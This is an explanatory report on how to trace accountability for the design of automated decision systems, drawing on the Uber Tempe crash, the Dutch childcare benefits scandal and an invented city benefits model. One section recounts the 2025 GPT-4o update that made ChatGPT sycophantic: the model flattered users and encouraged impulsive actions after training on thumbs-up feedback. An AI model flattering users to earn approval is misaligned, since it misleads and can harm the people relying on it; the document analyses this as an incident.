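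A design can have perfect traceability and still fail the tracing condition for meaningful human control, although the two are easy to confuse. For example, the links might lead only to a manager who signed the approval without reading it.

### How complete are the records?

Most of the available evidence is about model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,111 of these cards. Most models with many downloads had a card, but some cards were much more informative than others. Some discussed the data at least as much as the model.

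A model can have a model card and still be poorly documented. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), Hugging Face displays each model's general description file under the label "Model Card". The developer may have answered every question in the original proposal for model cards or written only two lines about installation.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) looked more closely at 100 cards. More than 90% covered the model's structure, the measures used to evaluate it and the computing power it needed. Only about 60% mentioned unsuitable uses, and about 20% covered interpretability. The study identified eleven kinds of information that recur in model cards, such as training data, limitations and licence. None of them covers the reasons for design choices or the alternatives developers rejected, so a developer could fill in all eleven and still leave out much of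 the design explanation.

Counting topics is also a weak test of whether the information is adequate. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) points out that three earlier studies of model cards had not compared the cards' contents with AI ethics guidelines. Public cards are also poor evidence of what organisations keep internally, because a city's private files could be much better or much worse.

Official registers can have similar problems, as Amsterdam's outdated entry for Smart Check shows.

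### Is it worth writing everything down?

Keeping records takes time, and builders can't be sure which choices will matter. Few engineers would have thought to justify in writing how they divided the data into training and test cases, but that was the most influential choice in the health insurance study.

Software can save much of this information automatically, including the random seed, the settings and the version of the data. The engineers then have to write down their reasons only for choices that someone disputed or that clearly affect how people are treated. If an apparently trivial choice turns out to matter, they can at least find out what it was and retrain the model with a different one.

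Good documentation may even attract users. *What's documented in AI?* reports an experiment that added detailed model cards to 42 popular models with little or no documentation. Adding a card was moderately correlated with an increase in weekly downloads. But more downloads don't reward developers for being honest about a model's faults, and a city that builds a model for its own use doesn't benefit from downloads.

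A more serious worry is that people will fill in the forms without thinking. *Transparency and Accountability* warns that companies might satisfy laws requiring explanations with "meaningless compliance answers". A statement on a card such as "the model may perform less well for some groups" is almost impossible to disprove and gives the reader no useful information. The city could instead require checkable statements, such as the percentage of innocent seasonal workers flagged, and let an independent reviewer send records back. Assurance cases need particular care because people who set out to support a claim tend to look for evidence in its favour. The city could ask a different team to write the strongest case against launching.

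Publishing records before launch could also help people game the system. *Transparency and Accountability* gives the example of someone who briefly moves money into an account because they know a lender's model will count it. If the city announced that frequent changes of income raise the score, some applicants might report the same income every month. This would matter less if the model relied on facts that cause errors, since applicants could then lower their scores only by making errors less likely. Secrecy gives limited protection, because people can learn a lot by trying different answers. The city can publish its reasons and test results and show the most easily exploited details only to an auditor.

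The hardest problem is that people edit their reasons to suit the reader. An engineer who expects a manager, an auditor or a judge to read the record may leave out the doubts, the disagreements and the pressure of a deadline. In the record of the decision to predict errors, the note that one engineer objected would be useful to the council but also to a lawyer suing the city, so a cautious manager might prefer that nobody wrote it down.

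Dated entries that nobody can change unnoticed would stop the city from inventing reasons after a complaint, but people could still write a misleading entry at the time. The city could let anyone who disagrees add an objection in their own words, and promise not to punish staff for recording a risk that later causes harm. Courts and councils could help if they treated organisations better for recording a risk and dealing with it sensibly than for avoiding writing it down. Even then, some of the real argument will go unrecorded, and an auditor will still have to look for stated reasons that don't fit the rest of the design.

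## Why is it hard to explain a design after an incident?

After an incident, investigators know what went wrong and whom it hurt, which nobody could know before deployment. They still have to work back to the design choices that contributed, and much of the evidence may belong to the people who made those choices. In the three cases below, an independent agency investigated a car crash, a regulator investigated a tax office, and a company investigated its own chatbot.

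### The test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed 49-year-old Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona (KPBS, 2019). The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

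The car had logged what its radar, cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) detected, and how the software interpreted it. Uber played the data back for the investigators, who built a timeline:

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | None |
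| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
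| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Detects an emergency and waits |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

Two design choices account for most of these rows. Whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it ignored the object's previously recorded positions, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object with no history of movement. The software also predicted paths from goals typical of each kind of object. A bicycle in a lane, for example, could have the goal of following the lane, but unknown objects and pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal. The software could still predict from a pedestrian's movements that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

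A third choice was to delay hard braking. If only hard braking could prevent a collision, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the danger remained after that second, the software braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. If it couldn't, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

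These choices combined with a limit on how quickly the software could increase its braking. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, removing the delay alone would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to 30–35 mph. With the looser limit that Uber adopted later, it would have fallen to 20–25 mph. The software could have avoided Herzberg within its braking limits only by predicting her path earlier.

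The NTSB also recorded Uber's reasons for some of its choices, and what the company changed afterwards:

| Design choice | Uber's stated reason | Change after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians away from crosswalks had no goal of crossing | None recorded | Crossing became a possible goal |
| Reclassified objects lost their history | None recorded | The software keeps the history |
| One-second delay before hard braking | False alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres | Uber removed the delay |
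| Volvo's own emergency braking was off during automated driving | The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes couldn't prioritise conflicting commands | Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on the priorities, so both systems can run |
| One operator in each car instead of two | Uber could run more cars, and a new tablet had simplified the work | Uber went back to two |

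The two choices with no recorded reason are the ones that kept the software from predicting Herzberg's path. Uber knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. It had used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for such pedestrians, and operators said they met them routinely. But this doesn't show whether the engineers decided to handle such pedestrians in a later version, argued about it, or never noticed the omission.

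The investigators were more successful at reconstructing what the operator did. She said she had been using the work tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no interaction. Records from streaming companies showed that her account played a television programme throughout the trip. The dashboard video could also have misled people, because Herzberg became visible in it only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found it much better lit than it looked in the video. They calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding.

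The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Simulations helped answer which designs would have prevented the crash, which is a separate question from how to assign blame to operators. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber found that its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash.

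Both companies had an interest in these results, and Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But a British organisation, Thatcham Research, also recreated the crash on a closed course. A standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

Because of a slight communication delay, the investigators couldn't tell whether the car began its gradual slowdown before the operator took the wheel. They also couldn't determine whether Herzberg had failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to stop, though they thought drugs in her blood might have affected her judgement.

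### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch benefits office, part of the tax administration, pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and checks their claims later. In the childcare benefits scandal, the office wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and demanded repayments, sometimes of thousands of euros. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) describes families who went bankrupt or broke apart, and thousands of children taken into foster care. The scandal brought down the Dutch government in 2021, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

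The Dutch data protection authority investigated one part of the affair, the use of applicants' nationality, in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2020). Since 2013 the office had used a model trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model combined several dozen indicators, such as the distance from the family's home to the childcare provider, into a risk score from 0 to 1. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, in principle including all those above 0.8. They could hold back a payment and ask for documents, but they couldn't see which indicators had raised the score.

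One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The office's director said that applications from people who weren't Dutch were more likely to be wrong. Nationality also mattered legally, because foreign parents must live in the Netherlands lawfully to qualify. But the indicator raised the scores of foreign parents even if they met that condition. The authority pointed out a better alternative, which would have grouped Dutch citizens with EU citizens registered in a Dutch municipality and with other foreigners who had a valid residence permit. The office never used it. The authority concluded that the indicator was unlawful and discriminatory.

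The office removed the indicator in October 2018. It explained that nationality no longer helped predict errors, partly because better public information and a better application form had reduced mistakes. It did not suggest that anyone had found the indicator unfair.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could check much of this because it obtained eight scorecards, which listed the model's indicators and their weights at different times between March 2016 and April 2019. The scorecards confirmed that the model had used nationality until October 2018. They also showed that it had not used second nationalities, so it treated a Dutch citizen with another passport as Dutch. But nobody had documented the model's training before March 2016, so for the first three years the authority had to rely on the tax administration's statement that the model had used nationality from the start.

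The model's purpose is also difficult to establish. In 2019 the director told the authority that the office wanted to catch mistakes early, so that parents wouldn't face large repayments later. This may be true, but the authority cites only the director's statement for it, not a document from 2013. The authority also reports that the office focused increasingly on fraud from 2011, partly because of political choices. If early help for parents was the main aim, it is odd that the staff who reviewed their applications didn't know what the model had identified as possibly wrong.

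Outside the model, staff used nationality to look for organised fraud. In July 2013 an employee requested a monthly list of all applicants' nationalities. The request form survived, but the employee had deleted the queries, citing data protection rules. One result turned up in an employee's own files. The authority couldn't establish whether the search ran every month, when it stopped, or what the employee did with the results.

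In January 2014, after a tip about false tax deductions involving 120 to 150 people, the office searched for everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had claimed benefits since the start of 2013. The search found 6,047 people who had applied for childcare benefit. The authority never learned why the office had widened the search so much. In its own summary, the office found no clear link between Ghanaian nationality and misuse of benefits.

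The tax administration's answers also made the investigation harder. In July 2017 it told the authority that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director admitted that these statements were wrong or incomplete. The authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said the tax administration had misled investigators several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*. The investigation took more than three years from the first tip to the published report.

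Even with the documents, people disagreed about motive. Some internal emails mentioned applicants' "ethnicity", and the tax administration later said the writers had meant nationality. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found discrimination based on nationality but not enough evidence of racial discrimination. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* instead concluded that using nationality had led to racial profiling.

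The authority did not investigate how much of the families' suffering came from the model. The tax administration said it had not used risk scores to choose cases for its organised-fraud team, only to add information to tips it had already received. According to Busuioc and colleagues, parents who tried to challenge the system learned that officials could not access the algorithm's inputs, and some officials reportedly justified decisions by saying that the algorithm had made them.

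### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished updating GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison called this account "relatively thin". But Willison (2025) welcomed the longer account that followed on 2 May, comparing it to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails.

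That longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), begins with how the company trains its models. The model answers a prompt, and several reward signals rate the answer on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety or whether users like it. Training then makes highly rated answers more likely. The developers make important design choices when they select the signals and decide how much each one counts.

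The April update combined several changes, including to how OpenAI used feedback, what the model remembered about users and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the model more sycophantic.

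The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o and discouraged sycophancy in its published guidelines, but had no specific test for it before launch. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

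The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had just trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to please people in the short term would probably do well in such a trial.

The explanation of the training is more tentative. OpenAI called it an "early assessment" and said each change may have played a part. To investigate further, the company could repeat the training without the new reward signal and compare the two models, but it reported no such experiment. It also didn't publish the weights of the reward signals, measurements of how often the model flattered people, or the names of those who approved the launch. Later incidents have also been hard to explain. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for some of its agents' misbehaviour.

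### When the original system no longer exists

Suppose a seasonal worker loses her home while a city is withholding her benefit. Two years later, a court asks why the city's model flagged her. By then the city has retrained the model four times and changed the threshold. To reproduce the decision, its engineers need the version of the model that was in use when she was flagged, her application as it stood then, and the code that turned it into inputs. The current model might give her a low score, and applying a post-hoc explanation method to it would not explain the original decision.

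Jankov and Piernot write in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that this problem is common among organisations that buy AI services. These organisations often record what they send to a service and what comes back, but not the model version, settings or thresholds. The supplier may meanwhile update or replace the model. Several companies can each hold part of the evidence, and the one with the legal duty to explain a decision may not have enough of it to do so.

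The ChatGPT incident shows how quickly a system can change. OpenAI launched the update on Thursday and Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday started restoring the older version, which took about a day. Someone investigating an answer from that week would need to know which model and instructions produced it, and therefore roughly when the user received it.

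Even with the right version, an investigator may not get the same answer, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a particular question once in every 1,000 attempts, asking the question 100 times gives only about a 10% chance of seeing that answer. The investigator would have to ask about 3,000 times for a 95% chance. Failing to reproduce an answer after a few tries is therefore poor evidence that the user invented it.

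Having evidence spread across several companies can help investigators if they can get all of it. In Tempe, the NTSB checked Uber's data on the car's movements against Volvo's recordings and found that they matched. Investigators also used the streaming companies' records to correct the operator's account. An applicant with a grievance against a city has no comparable power to collect evidence from the city's suppliers.

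### When people explain their own decisions

Knowing how something turned out makes it seem more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. OpenAI's testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy in the hands-on tests, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style, but in hindsight they appear to have given a clear warning. To judge whether the company should have delayed the update, it would help to know how often testers had said the same about earlier updates that caused no trouble. The case against Uber depends less on hindsight because Uber was already training its operators to expect pedestrians away from crosswalks before the crash.

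Hindsight can also affect the people who made a decision. They may sincerely remember having a better reason than the one they had at the time, or invent one. Uber gave its reason for the braking delay after the crash, but the reason fits the design well, because a delay gives the software time to discover that an apparent emergency is false. The Dutch director's explanation fits less well with the rest of the benefits system, so an investigator would have more reason to look for an early document that supports it.

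Trade secrecy lets an organisation explain itself without publishing the evidence. Busuioc and colleagues distinguish disclosure, which lets people see the original information, from explanation, in which the organisation under scrutiny chooses what to tell them. They warn that outsiders often cannot check an explanation. OpenAI's account is an explanation in this sense. The company's admission that it launched despite doubts makes the account more believable, since a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing fact, but readers can't tell whether it left out something worse.

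Outsiders can investigate an incident even when the design is secret. Uber's software was proprietary, but the company gave the investigators detailed data, and they published enough to explain the crash. The public could understand, without seeing the code, that the car discarded its record of a pedestrian's movements whenever it reclassified her.

The people who know most about a design may also have the most to lose by describing it. An engineer or official who expects a fine or a lawsuit has a reason to say as little as possible. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports that the Dutch authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million after investigating it, though this doesn't prove that fear of punishment caused the earlier false statements.

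### What would a recorder capture?

An event recorder keeps data about what a system did. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots should carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, to log their sensor data and internal state. A broader engineering standard, IEEE 7001, sets testable levels of transparency for different groups, including accident investigators, so a buyer can specify the level it needs.

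The Tempe crash is good evidence for recording a system's internal state as well as its surroundings. With only the dashboard video, investigators could have seen Herzberg appear out of the dark about two seconds before the car hit her. They would not have known that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and they might have blamed the sensors. Uber's equipment was not a test of the ethical black box or IEEE 7001, though, so the crash supports only detailed logs in general.

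A recorder for the city's model would save each application's inputs, score, model version and threshold, along with what the official saw and decided. These records could show why one person's payment stopped, but an investigator would still need group statistics and design records to explain a pattern across applicants.

Recording everything can also threaten people's privacy, especially when they tell a chatbot about their health or relationships. The city could restrict access to individual records and delete them after a fixed period, while keeping the model and its test results for longer. The Dutch employee's deletions show why these rules need care. The wording, purpose and dates of a search can remain useful even after the office deletes the personal data the search returned.

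The Dutch case is also unusually direct evidence for preserving details of each model version. Investigators could check whether the model had used nationality during the period covered by the scorecards, but not in the earlier years, when nobody had documented the training. The organisation, the benefit and the disputed indicator were the same in both periods, so the surviving records are the obvious explanation for the difference.

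A scorecard is enough to check for an indicator, but to reproduce every decision, an organisation has to keep the model itself and the surrounding software and settings. Keeping old models also lets a company go back to one when an update fails, as OpenAI did. If the company also kept the faulty version, out of public use, investigators could keep testing it.

### Would independent investigators help?

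Aviation investigators examine accidents to prevent more, while courts and other bodies decide who should pay or be punished. The NTSB investigates accidents in several kinds of transport the same way, without assigning blame, and US law bars people from using its accident reports as evidence when they sue for damages. This should make companies less afraid to cooperate, though it's impossible to tell from Uber's cooperation how much difference the rule made.

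A no-blame investigation provides only part of accountability as Bovens defines it, because it supplies much of the explanation but leaves the judgement and any consequences to someone else. The Dutch data protection authority needed information from the tax administration and could also punish it. Giving these jobs to separate bodies might have produced more candid answers, but the authority's power to demand documents and inspect computer systems was clearly useful when the tax administration's answers were wrong.

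The main advantage of an independent investigation over an internal review seems to be that it can correct false or incomplete accounts, as outside investigators did in Tempe and the Netherlands. But OpenAI published its internal review within a week of the withdrawal, while the outside investigations took about 20 months in Tempe and more than three years in the Netherlands. An organisation should therefore publish what it knows quickly and preserve the evidence for outside investigators. Incident-reporting laws can require some of this.

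It is harder to show that investigations prevent later accidents. Flying has become much safer, but airlines, manufacturers and regulators have changed many other things too. Uber made extensive changes after the Tempe crash, following its own review, an external review it commissioned, and discussions with the NTSB. We cannot tell from those changes how much the independent investigation added.

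Investigators also depend on other people to act. In 2017, after a crash in Florida, the NTSB recommended that six manufacturers find better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention. The next year, Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Arizona still had no safety-focused approval process for test cars when the report on the Tempe crash came out more than a year and a half after that crash. In 2024, Dutch News reported that the Dutch data protection authority said "very little has changed" in the government's use of algorithms since a parliamentary inquiry into the benefits scandal.

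The aviation model would need some changes to work for automated decisions about people. A plane crash is obvious, and investigators can begin work the same day, but a benefit model may delay thousands of payments without any one case looking like an accident. An independent investigator would need the power to examine results for whole groups, and to start when complaints or statistics suggest a pattern, before anyone can prove the model caused it.

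## Who answers for a design made by many people and by AI?

Suppose an inquiry establishes how the invented city withheld a seasonal worker's benefit until she lost her home. The training data included old files that recorded too many errors against seasonal workers. The head of the benefits office decided to predict errors of every kind. A supplier wrote the training software, an engineer set the threshold, and an official with two minutes per file agreed with the score. All of them contributed, and each can say that the harm wouldn't have happened without the others.

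### Many hands

Thompson (1980), a political theorist, called this the problem of many hands. In a modern government, so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top, or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. The city's mayor may never have heard of the threshold, and blaming the city as a whole lets the person who set it avoid blame.

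Thompson preferred to judge officials individually, by whether they helped cause the outcome and whether they acted voluntarily. The engineer might play down their causal role by saying that anyone else would have chosen the same threshold. They might also deny acting voluntarily by saying that they were following instructions or that nobody had told them about seasonal workers. Thompson wanted to work out when such excuses reduce a person's responsibility and when they remove it.

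If everyone has a good excuse, though, judging people individually leaves nobody responsible. Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart call this "the problem of many hands". They define it as a situation where it is reasonable to hold a group morally responsible for an outcome, but not to hold any of its members responsible (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*).

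Suppose four teams each make a change to a version of the city's model that treats innocent seasonal workers and other innocent applicants alike. Each team tests only its own change, finds that it opens a gap of 1.5 percentage points between the two groups, and reports that this is within the city's 2-point limit. Together the changes open a gap of 6 points. It seems unfair to blame any of the teams, because each did what the city asked. The gap went unnoticed because nobody had the job of testing the finished model. Whoever organised the work may be responsible, because they could have given somebody that job.

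*No One to Blame* (2026) is more pessimistic. It describes nine conditions under which it argues that accountability for AI is impossible. One is the sharing of responsibility among teams and levels of an organisation. The four teams suggest that an organisation can change at least this condition.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, recalls four barriers to accountability for software that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified in 1996: many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and owning software without being liable for it. Nissenbaum's example of many hands was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine involved in six known accidents with massive overdoses. If a technician quickly entered a certain wrong series of commands, the machine released radiation but reported an error, as if it had delivered none. The technician would then give the patient another dose. The people who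 might have answered for this ranged from several programmers to company executives.

### Someone else's part of the system

Responsibility for a design is harder to assign when the people who made it belong to different organisations. Programmers like to build software from modules, which are self-contained parts that other people can use without knowing how they work inside. For example, a power plant's intruder-detection system might begin as university research, which volunteers turn into free software with a ready-trained model. A company might then adapt the model to the plant's cameras.

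For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought preventing it was the job of someone elsewhere in the supply chain.

Whom participants held responsible depended on their own position in the supply chain. One participant who made general-purpose tools compared the work to making pipe-making equipment, which a customer had used to produce gun barrels. An engineer in the middle of the chain had built machine translation demonstrations from existing parts. This engineer didn't take full responsibility for the parts, because other people had made them, and thought the client who deployed the service should deal with any bias. Near the end of the chain, a technical lead at a company selling virtual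 reality to the defence industry was relieved that managers stood between the engineers and the customers.

Widder and Nafus did not think these people were making excuses, because the way their work was organised made harm seem remote. One said nobody higher up had given them time to think about responsible AI. A student building software to detect cancer did not know what the X-ray machine looked like, and so couldn't judge the limitations of the images. Better documentation of the dataset would not have helped much, because the student lacked the knowledge to interpret it.

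Interviews with 27 people can't show how often this attitude leads to harm, but other research describes similar problems. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) finds that poor record-keeping along the chain makes failures hard to locate, which creates a "nobody's fault" environment. Agyei reports that it isn't always clear who is responsible for designing, buying, monitoring and correcting clinical AI.

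An organisation at the end of the chain may also be unaware of risks it is supposed to manage. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, they may not know that they have created a risk, or the risk may appear only when several companies' products work together. In the city, the supplier knows how its training software behaves, and the benefits office knows how investigators used to choose their cases. Neither knows how the software will behave when it learns from those cases. This directly threatens the tracing condition, because nobody may be in a position to understand the whole system. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder and Nafus write that the supply chain "fractures the knowledge" people would need.

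Longer checklists won't solve this, because they are written as if each engineer could see the whole chain. Widder and Nafus prefer Lucy Suchman's idea of located accountability, in which people start from what they can see in their own position and build working relationships with others along the chain. A client asked one participant's team to track the movements of garment workers. She watched the client's videos of people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would record their breaks as idleness. Her team gave the project a low priority until the client went away. She acted because she had seen the workers, though she may have been the only person on the team who watched the videos. The city could leave such contact less to chance by having the supplier's engineers spend a week with the officials who will use the score.

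### The person nearest the accident

Suppliers can blame others up or down the supply chain, but an operator is easy to find and has often made a mistake. Elish calls an operator who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest to the technology absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

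Elish's examples include the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident worse. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in one vital tank, and the reading the operators used instead was misleading. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters where the accident began.

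In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot had disconnected, and the crew had responded wrongly. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, but not yet on this aircraft. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Research shows that people are bad at taking over suddenly, especially when automation has left them out of practice. The rules cover the software but not how pilots and software work together, so they leave only the pilot to blame.

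Elish doesn't claim that operators are blameless. In her own example, the Tempe crash, an attentive operator would have had time to respond, so the test car's operator had some control and failed to use it. But within days of the crash, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault, long before investigators explained how Uber's software had failed to predict the victim's path. It was a mistake to treat the operator's fault as a reason to stop looking for anyone else's.

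The Therac-25 technicians mostly escaped this kind of blame. They couldn't tell that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form when news of an accident breaks quickly. The city's official could also be blamed, because they have the formal power to overrule the score.

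### When oversight rules excuse a bad design

Laws that require human oversight can put more people in this position. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 policy documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some rely on staff discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight. The last group generally calls for staff to be able to disagree with the system, understand it, and consider other information.

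Green argues that people mostly can't provide the protection these policies promise. Police in London thought that matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. US judges often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score. In the studies Green cites, explanations did not help people use predictions better and sometimes led them to trust wrong ones. Training reduced people's tendency to defer to machines but did not eliminate it. A more encouraging evaluation found that child welfare staff in Allegheny County overruled many of an algorithm's errors.

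Asking staff to find a prediction system's mistakes is likely to give poor results, since organisations usually buy such a system because it predicts better than those same staff.

Green also argues that a rule leaving the final decision to a police officer makes it easier to defend leaders' choice to use an error-prone system. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched his face. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", though the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but their leaders had chosen to use the system.

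The city could check whether its own oversight works, but it would have to investigate some of the applications its official cleared. Of the 1,000 applications its model flags, 700 contain no errors. An official who cleared 200 of them at random would, on average, clear 140 without errors and 60 with errors. If an official who reads the files before clearing 200 gets the same result, the reading has added nothing. If 190 of the 200 contain no errors, the official is doing valuable work.

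Green wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence before they adopt an algorithm. They would have to justify using it at all, show that any human oversight they propose works, and publish their reasons for the public to review and approve. Green accepts that oversight can be improved, for example by having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice. But even a perfect reviewer would only correct wrong scores, which wouldn't help someone who objects to the purpose of the scoring.

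### Kuilman's case for tracing to those in charge

If the nearest person is often the wrong one to blame, tracing needs a better way to identify who is responsible. Kuilman uses the example of Pavel Durov, the creator of the messaging service Telegram, whom French authorities began to prosecute in 2024 on suspicion of facilitating crimes by its users. Durov replied that nobody would innovate if designers had to answer for misuse. Kuilman argues that none of three common tests of responsibility deals properly with designers.

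Under the causal test, people are responsible if something they did earlier led to the harm. Building Telegram helped to make certain crimes possible, so the test appears to apply to Durov. But many people may have worked on a technology, and years may pass between their work and the harm. What the designer knew also doesn't matter under this test. A designer who could not have foreseen the harm will say that causing it isn't enough to make them responsible, which leads to a test based on knowledge.

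On that test, people are responsible if they can respond to moral reasons and had enough reliable evidence that those reasons applied. It is hard to say how much they need to know. Requiring designers to have foreseen the particular harm would let nearly all of them plead ignorance, but nobody could meet a standard of foreseeing everything. Technology also affects the evidence people have. Someone using a biased search engine may respond sensibly to the documents it returns without realising what it left out. We can say they should have looked further, but only if they had reason to, which raises the same question about what they knew earlier.

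The third test, based on attitude, comes from Fischer and Ravizza's idea that people become responsible by learning to see themselves as fair targets of praise and blame. Children learn this as they grow up, but nobody has a comparable upbringing in answering for what a machine does. The test also implies that a designer who feels no responsibility has none. We could require designers to feel *appropriately* responsible, but to decide what is appropriate, we would again have to ask what they should have known.

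Kuilman therefore draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that an unjust situation can result from many people's normal, well-meant actions, so looking for one wrongful act may miss the cause. Kuilman adapts this idea and proposes tracing responsibility to the people who influence the process, benefit from it and can change it. They are not responsible for intentional misuse by others unless they knowingly let it continue. Kuilman considers Durov responsible by these criteria because he profited from Telegram, its large anonymous groups encouraged such uses, and he could have changed it.

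In the city, the criteria point away from the official:

| | Influence on the design | Benefit from it | Power to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| City council | Set the aim and the budget | Saves money | Can end the project |
| Head of the benefits office | Chose to predict any error | Meets a savings target | Can change what the model predicts |
| Supplier | Wrote the software and its standard settings | Earns fees | Can change the software for every customer |
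| Engineer | Set the threshold | Earns a salary | Can propose a change |
| Official | None | Earns a salary | Can overrule one score at a time |

### Is it fair to hold people responsible for what they couldn't know?

One objection comes from Matthias's principle that responsibility requires control, and therefore knowledge of the relevant facts. Suppose the supplier tested every group anyone suggested, but the city's model often flags recently widowed applicants, whose income changes for a reason nobody on the project had considered. Kuilman's criteria still apply to the supplier, but blaming it seems unfair.

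Responsibility can also mean having to explain and repair a harm, even without being to blame for it. If a well-trained dog breaks a neighbour's flowerpots, its owner should apologise and replace them, even if nobody could have seen it coming. Similarly, the city can expect the supplier to explain what happened, correct the software and contribute to compensation. Young separated responsibility for putting injustice right from blame for causing it. Kuilman is less careful about this distinction, and at one point calls the companies that stand to gain from a product "likely culpable". The criteria work much better for deciding who must explain and repair a harm than for deciding who deserves blame.

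Ignorance also stops being an excuse once widowed applicants complain, because the supplier then knows about the problem. If it does nothing for a year, it deserves blame for that year, even if it deserved none for the first week.

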